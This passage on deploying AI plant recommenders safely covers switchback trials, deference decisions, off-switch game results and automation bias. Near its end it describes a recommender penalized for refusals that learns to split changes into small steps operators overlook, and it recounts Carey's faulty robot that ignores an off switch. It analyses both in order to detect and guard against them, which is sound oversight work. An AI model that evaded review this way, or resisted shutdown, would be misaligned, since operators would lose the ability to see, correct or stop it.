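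Later methods relax some assumptions but still assume that the safety quantity can be measured. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) chooses its trials differently, and *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) allows more kinds of measurement noise, but both measure the safety quantity at every trial. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) measures or estimates the state of the process at each step, and its optimization program can relax the safety condition at a penalty.

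In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found that every implementation they knew of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the proper uncertainty bounds with rules of thumb, which voids the safety guarantee. They offer versions that restore it, including one that relies on $L$ but doesn't need a second smoothness assumption that is very hard to check. A team buying such software should ask which bounds it uses.

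Sui and colleagues also assume that a trial does not change the system being tested. Corrosion breaks this assumption, because a hot day leaves the pipe thinner than it was before. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) addresses safety limits that change over time, which is closer to the situation in an ageing plant. However, a program can follow a changing limit only if someone measures it.

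### Limited closed loop

An operator may accept a few changes per shift, while a recommender that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. Running the recommender in closed loop can therefore reveal problems that did not appear when it only gave advice, such as a valve that wears out from constant movement, or a recommender and a controller that keep reacting to each other.

The team should first let the recommender change only a few settings, within narrow caps, during hours when engineers are present, and until a fixed end date. The Chinese data centre likewise handed over its cooling units in steps. On the first day, the engineers should also make the recommender fail on purpose, for example by cutting off its data, to check that the old controller takes over smoothly. If it doesn't, or if the recommender's actions trip the protection system, the plant should go back to advisory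 mode.

### Why alternating days hide slow damage

The cooling-plant trial ran the new and old controllers on alternate days. This is a sound way to compare their energy use, because differences in weather average out and most of a controller's effect on energy use fades within hours of switching to the other.

Statisticians call such a trial a switchback experiment, and they call an effect that outlasts the handover a carryover effect. William Cochran first discussed carryover formally in 1939, according to *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025). Even short carryover makes the results less accurate. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) shows that, when effects fade gradually, the error of a simple comparison shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt[3]{T}$ over $T$ periods, so halving it takes at least eight times as much data. Discarding the periods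 just after each switch, as the cooling team did, reduces the error considerably.

Longer blocks leave more usable data after each switch, but there are fewer of them, so differences in weather balance out less well. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) treats this trade-off as central and randomizes the length of each block. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes a series of trials to find out how long effects last.

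None of this works for damage, because damage does not fade. Suppose a pipe loses metal at 0.018 inch a year under the new controller and 0.004 under the old one, the two rates measured at the Richmond refinery. The controllers alternate daily for 90 days, starting with the new one, and someone measures the wall every evening with a perfect gauge. The pipe loses about 0.0027 inch in all, nearly three times what it would have lost under the old controller alone. Yet the comparison would slightly favour the new controller, because the wall is on average about 0.00001 inch thicker on its days. Each of those days comes just before one of the old controller's, when the wall has had another day to thin.

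*Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists significant carryover among the reasons not to use switchback designs. To compare damage, a plant with two similar units can run one under each controller for months and measure the metal loss in both. A plant with one unit can put a fresh metal sample in the stream for each long block and weigh it afterwards, since a new sample carries no damage from the previous block.

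### What quiet days can prove

Trials often end with a statement that nothing went wrong, and a short calculation shows how much that is worth. If the chance of an accident is $p$ in each period, the chance of $n$ quiet periods in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a quiet record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

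The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided $n$ is above 30.

After 300 days without an accident, the upper bound on the risk of an accident is 1% a day. A plant with that risk would average more than three accidents a year, so the trial has ruled out only an extremely dangerous recommender. To support a rate of one accident in 10,000 years, a company would need about 30,000 plant-years without an accident, or 300 years at each of 100 plants.

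The rule also assumes that the periods are independent, which may not be true at a plant. If the 300 days covered only ten crude blends and the danger depends on the blend, there are ten observations, and the exact formula gives a bound of 26% per blend. Results from a hundred plants with the same recommender are not independent either if the same limit is missing at all of them.

The rule also holds only if the risk stays constant and people notice any harm in the period when it happens. Slow damage violates both conditions. In 2002 the Richmond pipe had enough metal left for about 1,540 days at its later corrosion rate. After 1,500 days without observed harm, the rule would have given a bound of 0.2% a day, its lowest so far, when the pipe was almost due for replacement.

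*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the rule's pessimism compounds when people combine several risks. After 300 days without an accident, the bound for each kind of accident is 1% a day, so a team that lists ten kinds and adds their bounds gets 10% a day. But the bound for all ten together is still 1%, because none of them happened in those days.

### Inspecting for slow damage

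The team can learn far more from measuring damage than from waiting for accidents, because a pipe loses metal every day before it bursts. The team needs baseline measurements from before the trial, taken at the same points and with the same instruments as the later ones.

| What to check | How to compare it | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Wall thickness | At marked points on every piece of pipe, including straight ones | Faster loss than the inspection schedule assumes |
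| Vibration | At the same load and speed each time | A steady rise, even below the alarm |
| Fouling | Heat transferred for the same flows and temperature difference, and pressure drop | Faster decline than after earlier cleanings |
| Laboratory samples | Dissolved metal, acidity and impurities at the same sampling points | More dissolved iron, which can come from corroding steel |
| Maintenance findings | Photographs and the working life of replaced parts | Parts that wear out early, or a new kind of damage |

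How long the trial must last depends on the gauge. If a thickness reading has a standard error of $\sigma$, the difference between two readings has a standard error of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. To detect an increase of $\Delta r$ in the yearly loss at two standard errors, the trial has to run for

$$T = \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{\Delta r}$$

years. With $\sigma = 0.005$ inch and the Richmond rates, which differ by 0.014 inch a year, $T$ is about one year. If the new controller runs only on alternate days, it is two. Three months is enough to measure energy savings but would miss even this fourfold increase in corrosion.

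Frequent readings allow an earlier warning. Rutten describes a test that compares the ordinary variance with one computed from successive differences:

$$s^2 = \frac{\sum (y_i - \bar y)^2}{n-1}, \qquad q^2 = \frac{\sum (y_{i+1} - y_i)^2}{2(n-1)}.$$

In a stable series, $s^2$ and $q^2$ are roughly equal. Weekly vibration readings of 20, 21, 22, 23 and 24 micrometres give $s^2 = 2.5$ and $q^2 = 0.5$, which suggests drift even though every reading may be far below the alarm. The same readings in the order 22, 20, 24, 21, 23 give $q^2 = 4.1$ and show no sign of a trend. Five readings are too few for a firm conclusion but enough to justify sending someone to look at the machine.

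Some damage becomes visible only when the plant shuts down and crews open the equipment. The team should keep the recommender's bounds where they are until that inspection, however good the savings look.

### When earlier results stop counting

Machines wear and lose their adjustment, and any process left to itself will drift from its initial state, as Box (1991) wrote in *Quality Improvement*. So a trial shows how the plant behaved at the time of the trial. Roesler's fictional engineer keeps running test cycles after finding the best settings, because someone might change the raw material or replace a thermocouple.

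Replacing a thermocouple can make a tested setting dangerous. Suppose the old one read 5 degrees too high, and the trial found no harm at set points up to 400. The equipment never got hotter than 395 during the trial. With an accurate replacement, the same set point of 400 heats it 5 degrees beyond the tested range. Technicians should therefore compare the old sensor with a reference and record the difference before they remove or adjust it, so that engineers can correct the records and the tested range by that amount.

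| Change | What it invalidates | Where to resume |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration by a known amount | Limits and tested ranges that use the sensor | Silent running, after correcting the records |
| New sensor with no comparison | The same, by an unknown amount | Silent running, then small planned changes |
| Identical replacement pump or pipe | The baseline for wear | The same stage, after new baseline measurements |
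| New feedstock or catalyst | The measured effects of the settings, and possibly some limits | Replay, after a review of the limits |
| Equipment of a different design or material | The list of limits and the effects | A new hazard study, then replay |
| Retrained model | Evidence about how the recommender behaves | Replay and silent running |

Retraining is the easiest of these changes to overlook because nothing in the plant looks different. The cooling-plant team retrained its networks every day, so its three months of operation tested many slightly different models. Those months are good evidence about the retraining procedure as a whole, but each new model starts with no record of running the plant without incident. A plant with more dangerous equipment should freeze the model during each stage and run an automatic replay before any new version goes live.

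## Deciding when the system should act, ask or hold back

A recommender that has passed its trials will still find changes that nobody has tested. It can apply such a change itself, propose it to an operator, or leave the settings alone. Deference means leaving a decision to a person by asking, holding back or accepting an override. The right amount of deference depends on how likely a change is to break an unmeasured safety limit, how much damage that would do, and how often an operator would stop it in time.

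### The three options in numbers

Suppose a change gains 5 if it is safe and loses 1,000 if it breaks an unmeasured limit, which has a probability of 1%. Acting is worth

$$0.99 \times 5 - 0.01 \times 1000 = -5.05.$$

Asking costs 0.5 in the operator's time. The operator catches 80% of bad changes but also refuses 10% of good ones, so asking is worth

$$0.99 \times 0.9 \times 5 - 0.01 \times 0.2 \times 1000 - 0.5 = 1.96.$$

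Holding back is worth 0, so the system should ask. The answer changes with the probability of harm and the skill of the operator.

| Probability of harm | Bad changes the operator catches | Act | Ask | Hold back | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | −5.05 | 1.96 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.1% | 80% | 4.00 | 3.80 | 0 | Act |
| 1% | 30% | −5.05 | −3.05 | 0 | Hold back |

The danger is confusing the first two rows. If the true probability is 1% but the system's model estimates it at 0.1%, the system acts because it expects to gain 4.00, but it loses 5.05 on average. Asking would have been better by 7 points per decision.

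If the operator catches 80% of bad changes, acting is best when the probability of harm is below about 0.125%, asking is best between about 0.125% and 2%, and holding back is best above that. If the operator catches only 30%, asking is best only between about 0.33% and 0.57%. When the probability of harm is 1%, operators have to catch more than 60% of bad changes for asking to be better than holding back.

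If the penalty for asking rises from 0.5 to 3, holding back becomes the best option in the first row. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems in which experts have limited capacity, so the penalty for deferring depends on how busy they are. During a start-up, an operator may be answering a dozen alarms and have no time to judge a proposal.

Holding back is worth 0 only if the present settings are safe, and a change in feed or weather can make them unsafe. A recommender that holds back should therefore tell the operators that it has stopped advising, so they know the settings need their attention.

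### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses the same three options for a robot. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a person. It can act without consulting her, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, she either allows the action or switches the robot off.

The main result rests on four premises. The robot's goal is whatever the person values, but the robot doesn't know $U$ exactly. The person does know it, and decides accordingly. Waiting costs nothing. The benefit of waiting over the better of the other two options is then

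$$\Delta = \min\big\{E[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; E[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\big\}.$$

If the operator always decides correctly and asking has no downside, the benefit of waiting for the plant change is the smaller of 4.95 and 10, so waiting is worth 4.95 more than holding back. If the probability of harm were one in a million, the benefit would still be 0.001. Waiting never makes the robot worse off. It helps whenever the robot gives some probability to both benefit and harm, because the operator's decision contains information about $U$, so the robot has a reason to wait without a separate rule telling it to obey.

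A small penalty for asking is enough to break this result, since a benefit of 0.001 doesn't outweigh a penalty of 0.5. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results hold only if human feedback carries no penalty. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) states that, for experts in general, asking is worthwhile only when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the penalty.

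The premise of a perfect person is also unrealistic, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relax it. In their second model, the person allows the action with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. She errs mostly when little is at stake. An operator who refuses 10% of changes worth 5 has a $\beta$ of about 2.3. The same formula gives this operator a chance of about 1 in $9^{200}$ of allowing a change that loses 1,000, so the model's operator would never miss a disaster. Real operators miss an unmeasured limit because they can't see it, and a bigger loss does not make it more visible. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers a different kind of mistake, in which a person can't distinguish two options of nearly equal value. An unmeasured limit can make two options look the same when one is worth 1,005 less than the other.

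### When the system is wrongly certain

Uncertainty gives a system a reason to defer only if it covers the ways the system might be wrong. In the earlier example with two settings and a pipe that has no stress gauge, moving from (4, 5) to (5, 5) raises earnings by 10. If the model's predictions have a standard error of 1, a loss is ten standard errors away, so the calculated benefit of waiting is practically zero and any fee for waiting makes the system act. But the move exceeds the pipe's hidden limit, and an ensemble of models that all lack the stress variable would give no warning.

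Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in a footnote that even a robot that knew exactly what a person valued might lack a key fact that she has, and so choose something she knows to be disastrous. They also warn that an overconfident system is hard to correct, while an underconfident one is ineffective. Simply inflating the system's uncertainty therefore doesn't solve the problem.

A refusal ought to correct a system that was wrong. If $p$ is the probability of harm before asking, then after a refusal it becomes

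$$\frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p + 0.1\,(1-p)}.$$

A refusal raises $p$ from 1% to 7.5%, but if $p$ starts at zero, it stays there no matter how many operators refuse, and the program attributes every refusal to human error. A model with no variable for pipe stress behaves as if $p$ were zero.

#### How missing variables affect obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that when people make mistakes, a robot can do better by inferring what they want from their orders and acting on that than by obeying every order. The proof assumes that the robot's model is correct. In simulations with ten available actions, robots whose models left out features that the person cared about obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra features were more obedient, and still did better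 than robots that always obeyed. Engineers who are unsure whether a quantity matters should therefore include it in the machine's model.

Milli and colleagues also devised a test for missing features. The robot starts by obeying every order, for ten rounds in their experiment. It fits its model to each order separately, then checks whether the fitted model would have chosen the ordered action. A model with no missing features nearly always passes this check. If the robot's model often fails, a feature is probably missing, and the robot keeps obeying. Robots with this test performed better than robots without it when features were missing, and about as well when none were.

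Suppose a plant's model counts only earnings and energy use, and an operator insists on a setting that earns less and uses more energy. No weighting of the two can justify that choice, so the operator is either mistaken or protecting something the model omits. An engineer should find out which.

#### An override that bypasses the model

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, criticized the off-switch result for relying on the robot's beliefs in the situation where the switch is most needed. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the theory behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a programming error reverses a sign in the robot's formula for what people value. The error occurs in 10% of robots and does harm half the time, so 5% of cases lose 50 each. The average loss across all cases is 2.5, which is more than the robot's maximum possible earnings of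 2.

Adding an off switch that the robot may ignore changes nothing, because the faulty robot calculates that it should ignore the switch. If the designers instead hard-code the robot to stop when told, the person has a strategy that earns 0.9 on average. But the loss returns if the robot can avoid the situations where the switch works. Carey therefore argues for systems that stay safe even if their beliefs are wrong, as long as one small, verified part works.

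For a plant, that part can be a switch in the ordinary control system that disconnects the recommender without using its model, like the one the operators had in the cooling-plant trial. The recommender should also not control anything that helps operators decide when to use the switch, such as alarm thresholds.

Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a system might not value learning, or might value it but not be certain to learn what people want.

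### When the operator and the system know different things

A recommender may read 800 sensors, while an operator can hear a pump starting to fail. Garber and colleagues extended the off-switch game to cases like this, where each side has only part of the information. The system can always defer if the person has all of its information, and never needs to if it has all of the person's. When each has information the other lacks, the best joint policy sometimes has the system act without asking, even if the person is perfectly rational.

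Their example is an assistant that deletes files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely.

| Computer | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best by approving only on version 2.0, and the average result is 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75.

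This works because the loss from running old code on the wrong computer is only 1. If the loss were 1,000, the assistant's best policy would be to refuse to run old code and ask about new code, for an average of 1.25. When the possible loss is that large, the system's information is more useful for deciding when to hold back than for deciding when to act alone.

Garber's team also found that giving the person more information can make the best policy defer less. *Human Control* (2023) proves that such a system will shut down when it should if several conditions hold, including that it has access to what the person has observed. Recommenders don't meet this condition, because nobody enters a smell or a noise in the plant records.

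#### Why a request needs a reason

Asking may achieve nothing if the operator doesn't know why the system is asking. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that detects a broken shelf bracket its supervisor can't see. Picking an item from the shelf is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The supervisor thinks there is a 30% chance that it is unsound, so the job looks worth doing:

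$$0.7 \times 430 - 0.3 \times 840 = 49.$$

She would approve the job even if the robot asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the shelf collapses. If she instead took a request as a sign that the robot had found a hazard, she would stop the job, and the team would gain 96 on average.

A plant recommender usually has no information about the hazard, but it may be able to detect that a proposal is unusual. If it words every request to operators the same way, they learn nothing from being asked. Operators can work out what to check from a specific message, such as "4 degrees above the highest tested temperature".

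Tong's model builds on *The Oversight Game* (2025), in which the person cannot override a system that acts without asking. A plant should not copy that feature, because its operators need to be able to intervene at any time, including when the system has not asked.

### Learning when to defer

Engineers can also train a program to decide which cases to pass to a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions together. A classifier $h$ predicts the right answer $Y$ from the recorded information $x$, and a rejector $r$ decides whether to use that prediction ($r=0$) or the expert's answer $M$ ($r=1$). Training aims to minimize the rate of mistakes by whichever of them decides:

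$$E\big[\mathbf 1\{h(x)\neq Y\}\,\mathbf 1\{r(x)=0\} + \mathbf 1\{M\neq Y\}\,\mathbf 1\{r(x)=1\}\big].$$

The best rejector defers to the expert when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. If the classifier estimates a 90% probability that a change is safe, and operators are right in 95% of similar cases, the rejector defers to the operators. This version counts all mistakes equally, but the method also allows some to be weighted more heavily than others. A plant would need this because approving a disastrous change is far worse than refusing a good one.

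Training the two functions together lets a simple classifier specialize in the cases that experts find hard. A classifier trained on its own is fitted to every case, including those it will later hand over to experts, and may fit none of them well.

The training data must include the recorded information, the right answer and the expert's decision for each case. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) identifies the availability of right answers and expert decisions as one of the main obstacles. At a plant, the right answer is often missing where it matters most, because nobody finds out whether a change the operator refused would have been dangerous, and damage from an accepted change may take years to appear.

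Bad changes are also rare. If 1,000 proposals each have a 1% chance of harm, about ten will be bad. Even if inspectors could identify all ten, an estimate that operators catch 80% of them would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points. That isn't precise enough to rule out a catch rate of 60%, and below that rate holding back is better than asking.

Experts may also use information that the program lacks. A doctor may have read a patient's medical records when the program has only the X-ray. Mozannar and Sontag recognize that this makes it hard to tell when to defer. At Box's reactor, where operators raised the pressure when they saw froth, a rejector without a record of froth would treat frothing and calm batches alike, so it could not pick out the batches in which the operator's view was most valuable.

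Experts' reliability also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites an exercise in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 83% of healthy scans in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. The paper's method gives the rejector, the component that decides when to defer to the expert, a running record of whether the expert's recent answers were right. It outperformed standard methods on three tasks with simulated experts. But the record grows only when the system defers and someone later checks the answer, and a plant may not be able to check an operator's judgement about corrosion until the next shutdown.

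### Choosing which side effects to ask about

A recommender that asked about every possible side effect would exhaust its operators. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh developed a way to choose a few useful questions. Their program sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change, and those whose status is unknown. It treats the unknown ones as forbidden until a person gives permission to change them.

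The program first drops any feature that it would have no reason to change, whatever answers it received. It then picks the question with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between what it earns after asking that question and what it could have earned by asking a better one.

For example, a recommender has found five plans with different side effects on the rest of the site, and it may ask about two of those effects.

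| Side effects of the plan | Gain |
|---|---|
| Less steam for other units, more wastewater | 10 |
| Less steam for other units, more use of cooling water | 9 |
| More use of cooling water | 7 |
| Less steam for other units | 6 |
| None | 0 |

If the recommender bases its questions on the most profitable plan, it will ask about steam and wastewater. It will then earn nothing if only the cooling water may change, whereas asking about cooling water would have earned it 7.

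| The question covers | Worst case | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and wastewater | Only cooling water may change | 7 |
| Steam and cooling water | Steam and wastewater may change, cooling water may not | 4 |
| Wastewater and cooling water | Steam and wastewater may change, cooling water may not | 10 |

The best question is therefore about steam and cooling water. Zhang and colleagues tested their method in 1,500 simulated navigation tasks, where a robot had to cross a room without knowing which carpets it was allowed to dirty. The method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in much less time. Its advantage over simpler methods was greatest when the robot could ask about only a few of many relevant carpets. In a follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, the program starts with no plan known to be safe and tries to find one, or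 prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

Treating the unknown as forbidden is a good default for a plant, but the original method assumes that the program has a complete model of its surroundings and a list of every feature it might affect. The program can request permission to send more water to the wastewater plant, but not to thin a pipe wall if wall thickness isn't on the list.

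*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) addresses side effects that the program has no information about, such as dirtying a rug by pushing a box across it. The program can learn about them from user feedback, or people can change the surroundings to reduce the harm. In an industrial plant, for example, people could replace a pipe with one made of better steel, which would help even if nobody thought to ask about the pipe.

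### Avoiding interventions may mean avoiding detection

Once a recommender is in use, operators refuse some of its proposals and occasionally switch it off. Developers may want to use these interventions as training data. The simplest way is to penalize the program each time someone intervenes.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, explain why training a program only to avoid interventions can fail. An intervention shows that something was unacceptable but not what the program should have done instead. In one experiment, a supervisor stopped a simulated lunar lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. A program trained only to avoid these stops learned to avoid them by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

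How much a program can learn depends on when the supervisor steps in. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy avoids all interventions. If the supervisor stops just one particular mistake, almost any policy avoids them, including useless ones. The remedy that Pronovost's team proposes, called RIFT, starts from an existing policy $\pi_0$ and maximizes the long-run total of

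$$-\phi(s,a) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(s)\,\|\,\pi_0(s)\big].$$

Here $\phi$ is the probability that the supervisor intervenes after action $a$ in state $s$, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy $\pi$ departs from the old one, and $\omega$ is a weight. The program keeps its old behaviour except where interventions lead it to change. RIFT improved performance under many intervention rules, even when the supervisor intervened late. It didn't help when the starting policy contained no information beyond what the interventions provided.

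All the supervisors in these experiments were simulated, and most intervened when an action's true long-run value was too far below that of the best action. Plant operators can't do that for an unmeasured limit because they don't know the true value either, so their interventions depend on what they notice.

Penalizing a program for refused proposals could teach it to split large changes into small ones, and more training could make this worse. Suppose operators refuse 80% of proposals to raise a temperature by 10 degrees at once, but only 5% of proposals to raise it by 1 degree. Ten small proposals lead to 0.5 refusals on average, compared with 0.8 for the large one, and operators accept all ten about 60% of the time. The program would therefore learn to propose small steps, and the plant would often end up just as hot. This can happen even if the program has no concept of deception, because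 it incurs fewer penalties by proposing changes that operators overlook.

RIFT penalizes departures from the old policy, which would slow such a drift. But the published algorithm starts each round of training from the latest policy, so the reference point can move, just as it can when a step cap is measured from the last accepted setting.

To find out what a program has learned, engineers can review a random sample of accepted changes, checking how far settings have moved in total over several months and what inspections found. If refusals fall from 10% to 2% of proposals but reviewers find as many unacceptable changes as before, the program has learned to avoid detection. If both fall, it has probably learned something useful, though only inspections can show whether hidden damage has slowed. Using refusals as clues to missing limits is safer than rewarding the program when its proposals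 are accepted.

### Triggers that do not depend on the model's confidence

A model that lacks a variable can't detect when that variable matters, so some decisions to defer should depend on facts outside the model. Engineers can put a few simple rules for these decisions in separate software that the optimizer cannot change. This follows Carey's advice to rely on a small part that people can verify.

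| Trigger | Where the signal comes from | What the recommender does | When it may resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| New feedstock | Delivery records and laboratory analysis | Holds back, and operators choose the settings | After engineers have reviewed the limits for that feed |
| Recent maintenance | Work orders for sensors, valves and vessels | Holds back on every setting that the work could affect | After technicians have checked the sensors and taken new baseline measurements |
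| Setting outside the tested range | A fixed table of tested combinations and how long each test lasted | Asks and states how far outside the range the proposal is, or holds back if it exceeds a cap | After a planned test |
| Disagreement with physics | An independent heat or mass balance | Holds back | After someone has found the faulty reading or the error in the model |
| Unexplained refusal | The operator's entry in the log | Withdraws the proposal on every shift | After an engineer has talked to the operator |

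The feedstock trigger, like a step cap, needs a fixed reference. Sulfur in the Richmond refinery's crude oil rose by only about 2% a year, so a rule there should have compared the sulfur in each delivery with the level at the last corrosion review, not with the previous few deliveries.

A heat balance can expose a bad sensor without a learned model. Suppose the readings show a hot stream losing 1,000 kilowatts in a heat exchanger, while 10 kilograms of water per second on the other side warm by 20 degrees Celsius, which takes only about 840 kilowatts. If little heat normally escapes to the surroundings, at least one reading is wrong or something is leaking. The recommender should not use either stream's readings until someone finds the cause.

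Good triggers can also save operators' time. Suppose they fire for one proposal in five, and that 4.6% of those proposals are dangerous, compared with only 0.1% of the rest. The overall rate of dangerous proposals is then the same 1%.

| Policy | Average value per proposal |
|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 1.96 |
| Hold back when a trigger fires, otherwise ask | 3.04 |
| Hold back when a trigger fires, otherwise act | 3.20 |

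Acting on the remaining proposals is worth only 0.16 more than asking about them, and it is much riskier. If the triggers miss some dangers and 0.5% of those proposals would cause harm, acting on them loses money, while asking is still worth about 3 per proposal. Acting is better than asking only if the rate of harm is below about 0.125%. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is this low would take about 2,400 independent changes without harm, as well as inspections for slow damage. Most plants should therefore start with a system that asks whenever no trigger has fired.

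The trigger for unexplained refusals is the easiest to undermine, because the next shift may accept what the last one refused. With this section's figures, one refusal raises the probability of harm from 1% to 7.5%. If a second operator then approves the change, the probability falls only to 1.8%, even if the two operators judge independently and equally well. Acting at that point is worth −12.7, less than acting without asking anyone. The proposal should stay blocked until someone has asked the first operator what was wrong.

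## Making the operator's review and the plant's safeguards work

An operator's review protects a plant only if the operator can recognize a bad recommendation. When a recommendation would break an unmeasured limit, every number on the screen may look normal. The operator then needs some other clue, such as a noise, a note in the logbook or the memory of an old fault. Experiments show that people often fail to notice that advice is wrong even when the evidence against it is on the screen.

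### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a plant can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator with the rest, which includes monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Skills fade without use, but operators usually have to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which requires more skill than average. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who takes over in an emergency has no time to do this.

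Even highly motivated people cannot usefully watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Having them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because they can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also pointed out that companies install a computer because it weighs more factors than a person can, then give a person the "impossible task" of checking its decisions.

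An operator cannot repeat a search through 100,000 combinations of settings, but can still judge whether the result is acceptable and may know about dangers missing from the recommender's data. Bainbridge expected this knowledge to be lost, because the automated plants of her time relied on people who had once controlled them by hand, and later generations would not have that experience.

### Why people follow wrong advice

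Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without properly weighing other evidence. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey measured it with 88 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system, a job much like supervising an automated plant. The students trained for about four hours to find faults by hand and had to pass a test. They then got an automated aid that diagnosed each fault and carried out the repair if they agreed. The experimenters warned them that the aid was not perfect and told them always to check its diagnosis against readings they could open with a mouse click.

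After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the students who had never seen it fail, 20.4% accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had seen it fail once, at the start of the session. The number of correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference.

Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis, and five of them had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Four of those five seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in. A plant therefore can't use a log of the charts an operator opened to prove that the operator checked a recommendation.

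*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that between 21% and 75% of participants followed wrong advice in earlier experiments with similar tasks, which means that between 25% and 79% did not. In the earlier worked example, asking was better than holding back only if operators caught more than 60% of bad changes. The experimental results fall on both sides of that threshold, so the variation is large enough to change what a recommender should do.

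The 75% figure comes from a 24-participant experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. During training, some participants saw the aid miss faults altogether. They later overlooked fewer faults when the aid gave no alarm, but they were no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. Training seems to protect people mainly against the kind of failure they have experienced.

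Long experience helps people reject wrong advice, but not reliably. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a test in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Manzey and colleagues cite a study in which pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft followed wrong advice even though the aircraft's movement contradicted it. A plant operator might likewise follow a wrong recommendation despite hearing a pump rattle.

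### Recent experiments in simulated control rooms

Ung (2025), in *Effects of Automated Diagnostic Tools on Human Performance during Failure Management*, used a simulated chemical plant in which one fault sets off many alarms at once. In an experiment with 20 people, a diagnostic tool reduced mental workload and helped participants understand what was happening, especially when the fault was complex. In another experiment with 20 people, the tool sometimes failed. Participants then became slower and less accurate, and they kept following the tool's wrong diagnoses even though they reported trusting it less. Plant managers who want to know how much operators rely on a recommender should therefore observe what operators do as well as ask them.

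In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), 47 people ran a simulated formaldehyde plant through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes each. One group had procedures on the screen, and the other also had an AI panel that showed the likely cause and suggested a value for the controller. The AI group reacted faster, reported less workload and had fewer alarms, but the two groups were about equally successful at recovering the plant. According to the abstract, the AI improved participants' awareness of the situation, but the detailed results show lower awareness scores in the AI group. Eye-tracking showed that this group concentrated on the suggestions instead of the procedures.

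Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggestions as ideal and counted departures from them as errors, so their experiment can't show whether people would reject bad advice. It does show that when alarms multiplied, participants with the AI found it hard to recover the plant and follow the suggestions precisely. Under that workload, people have little attention left to check whether a suggestion is right.

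Explanations seem to help most when they are specific. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) found that people and an AI system performed better together when the people knew about a particular weakness of the system. For a recommender, such an explanation might read "no reading for corrosion in the gas-oil line". An operator can act on that more easily than on a chart of how the model weighted 800 sensors.

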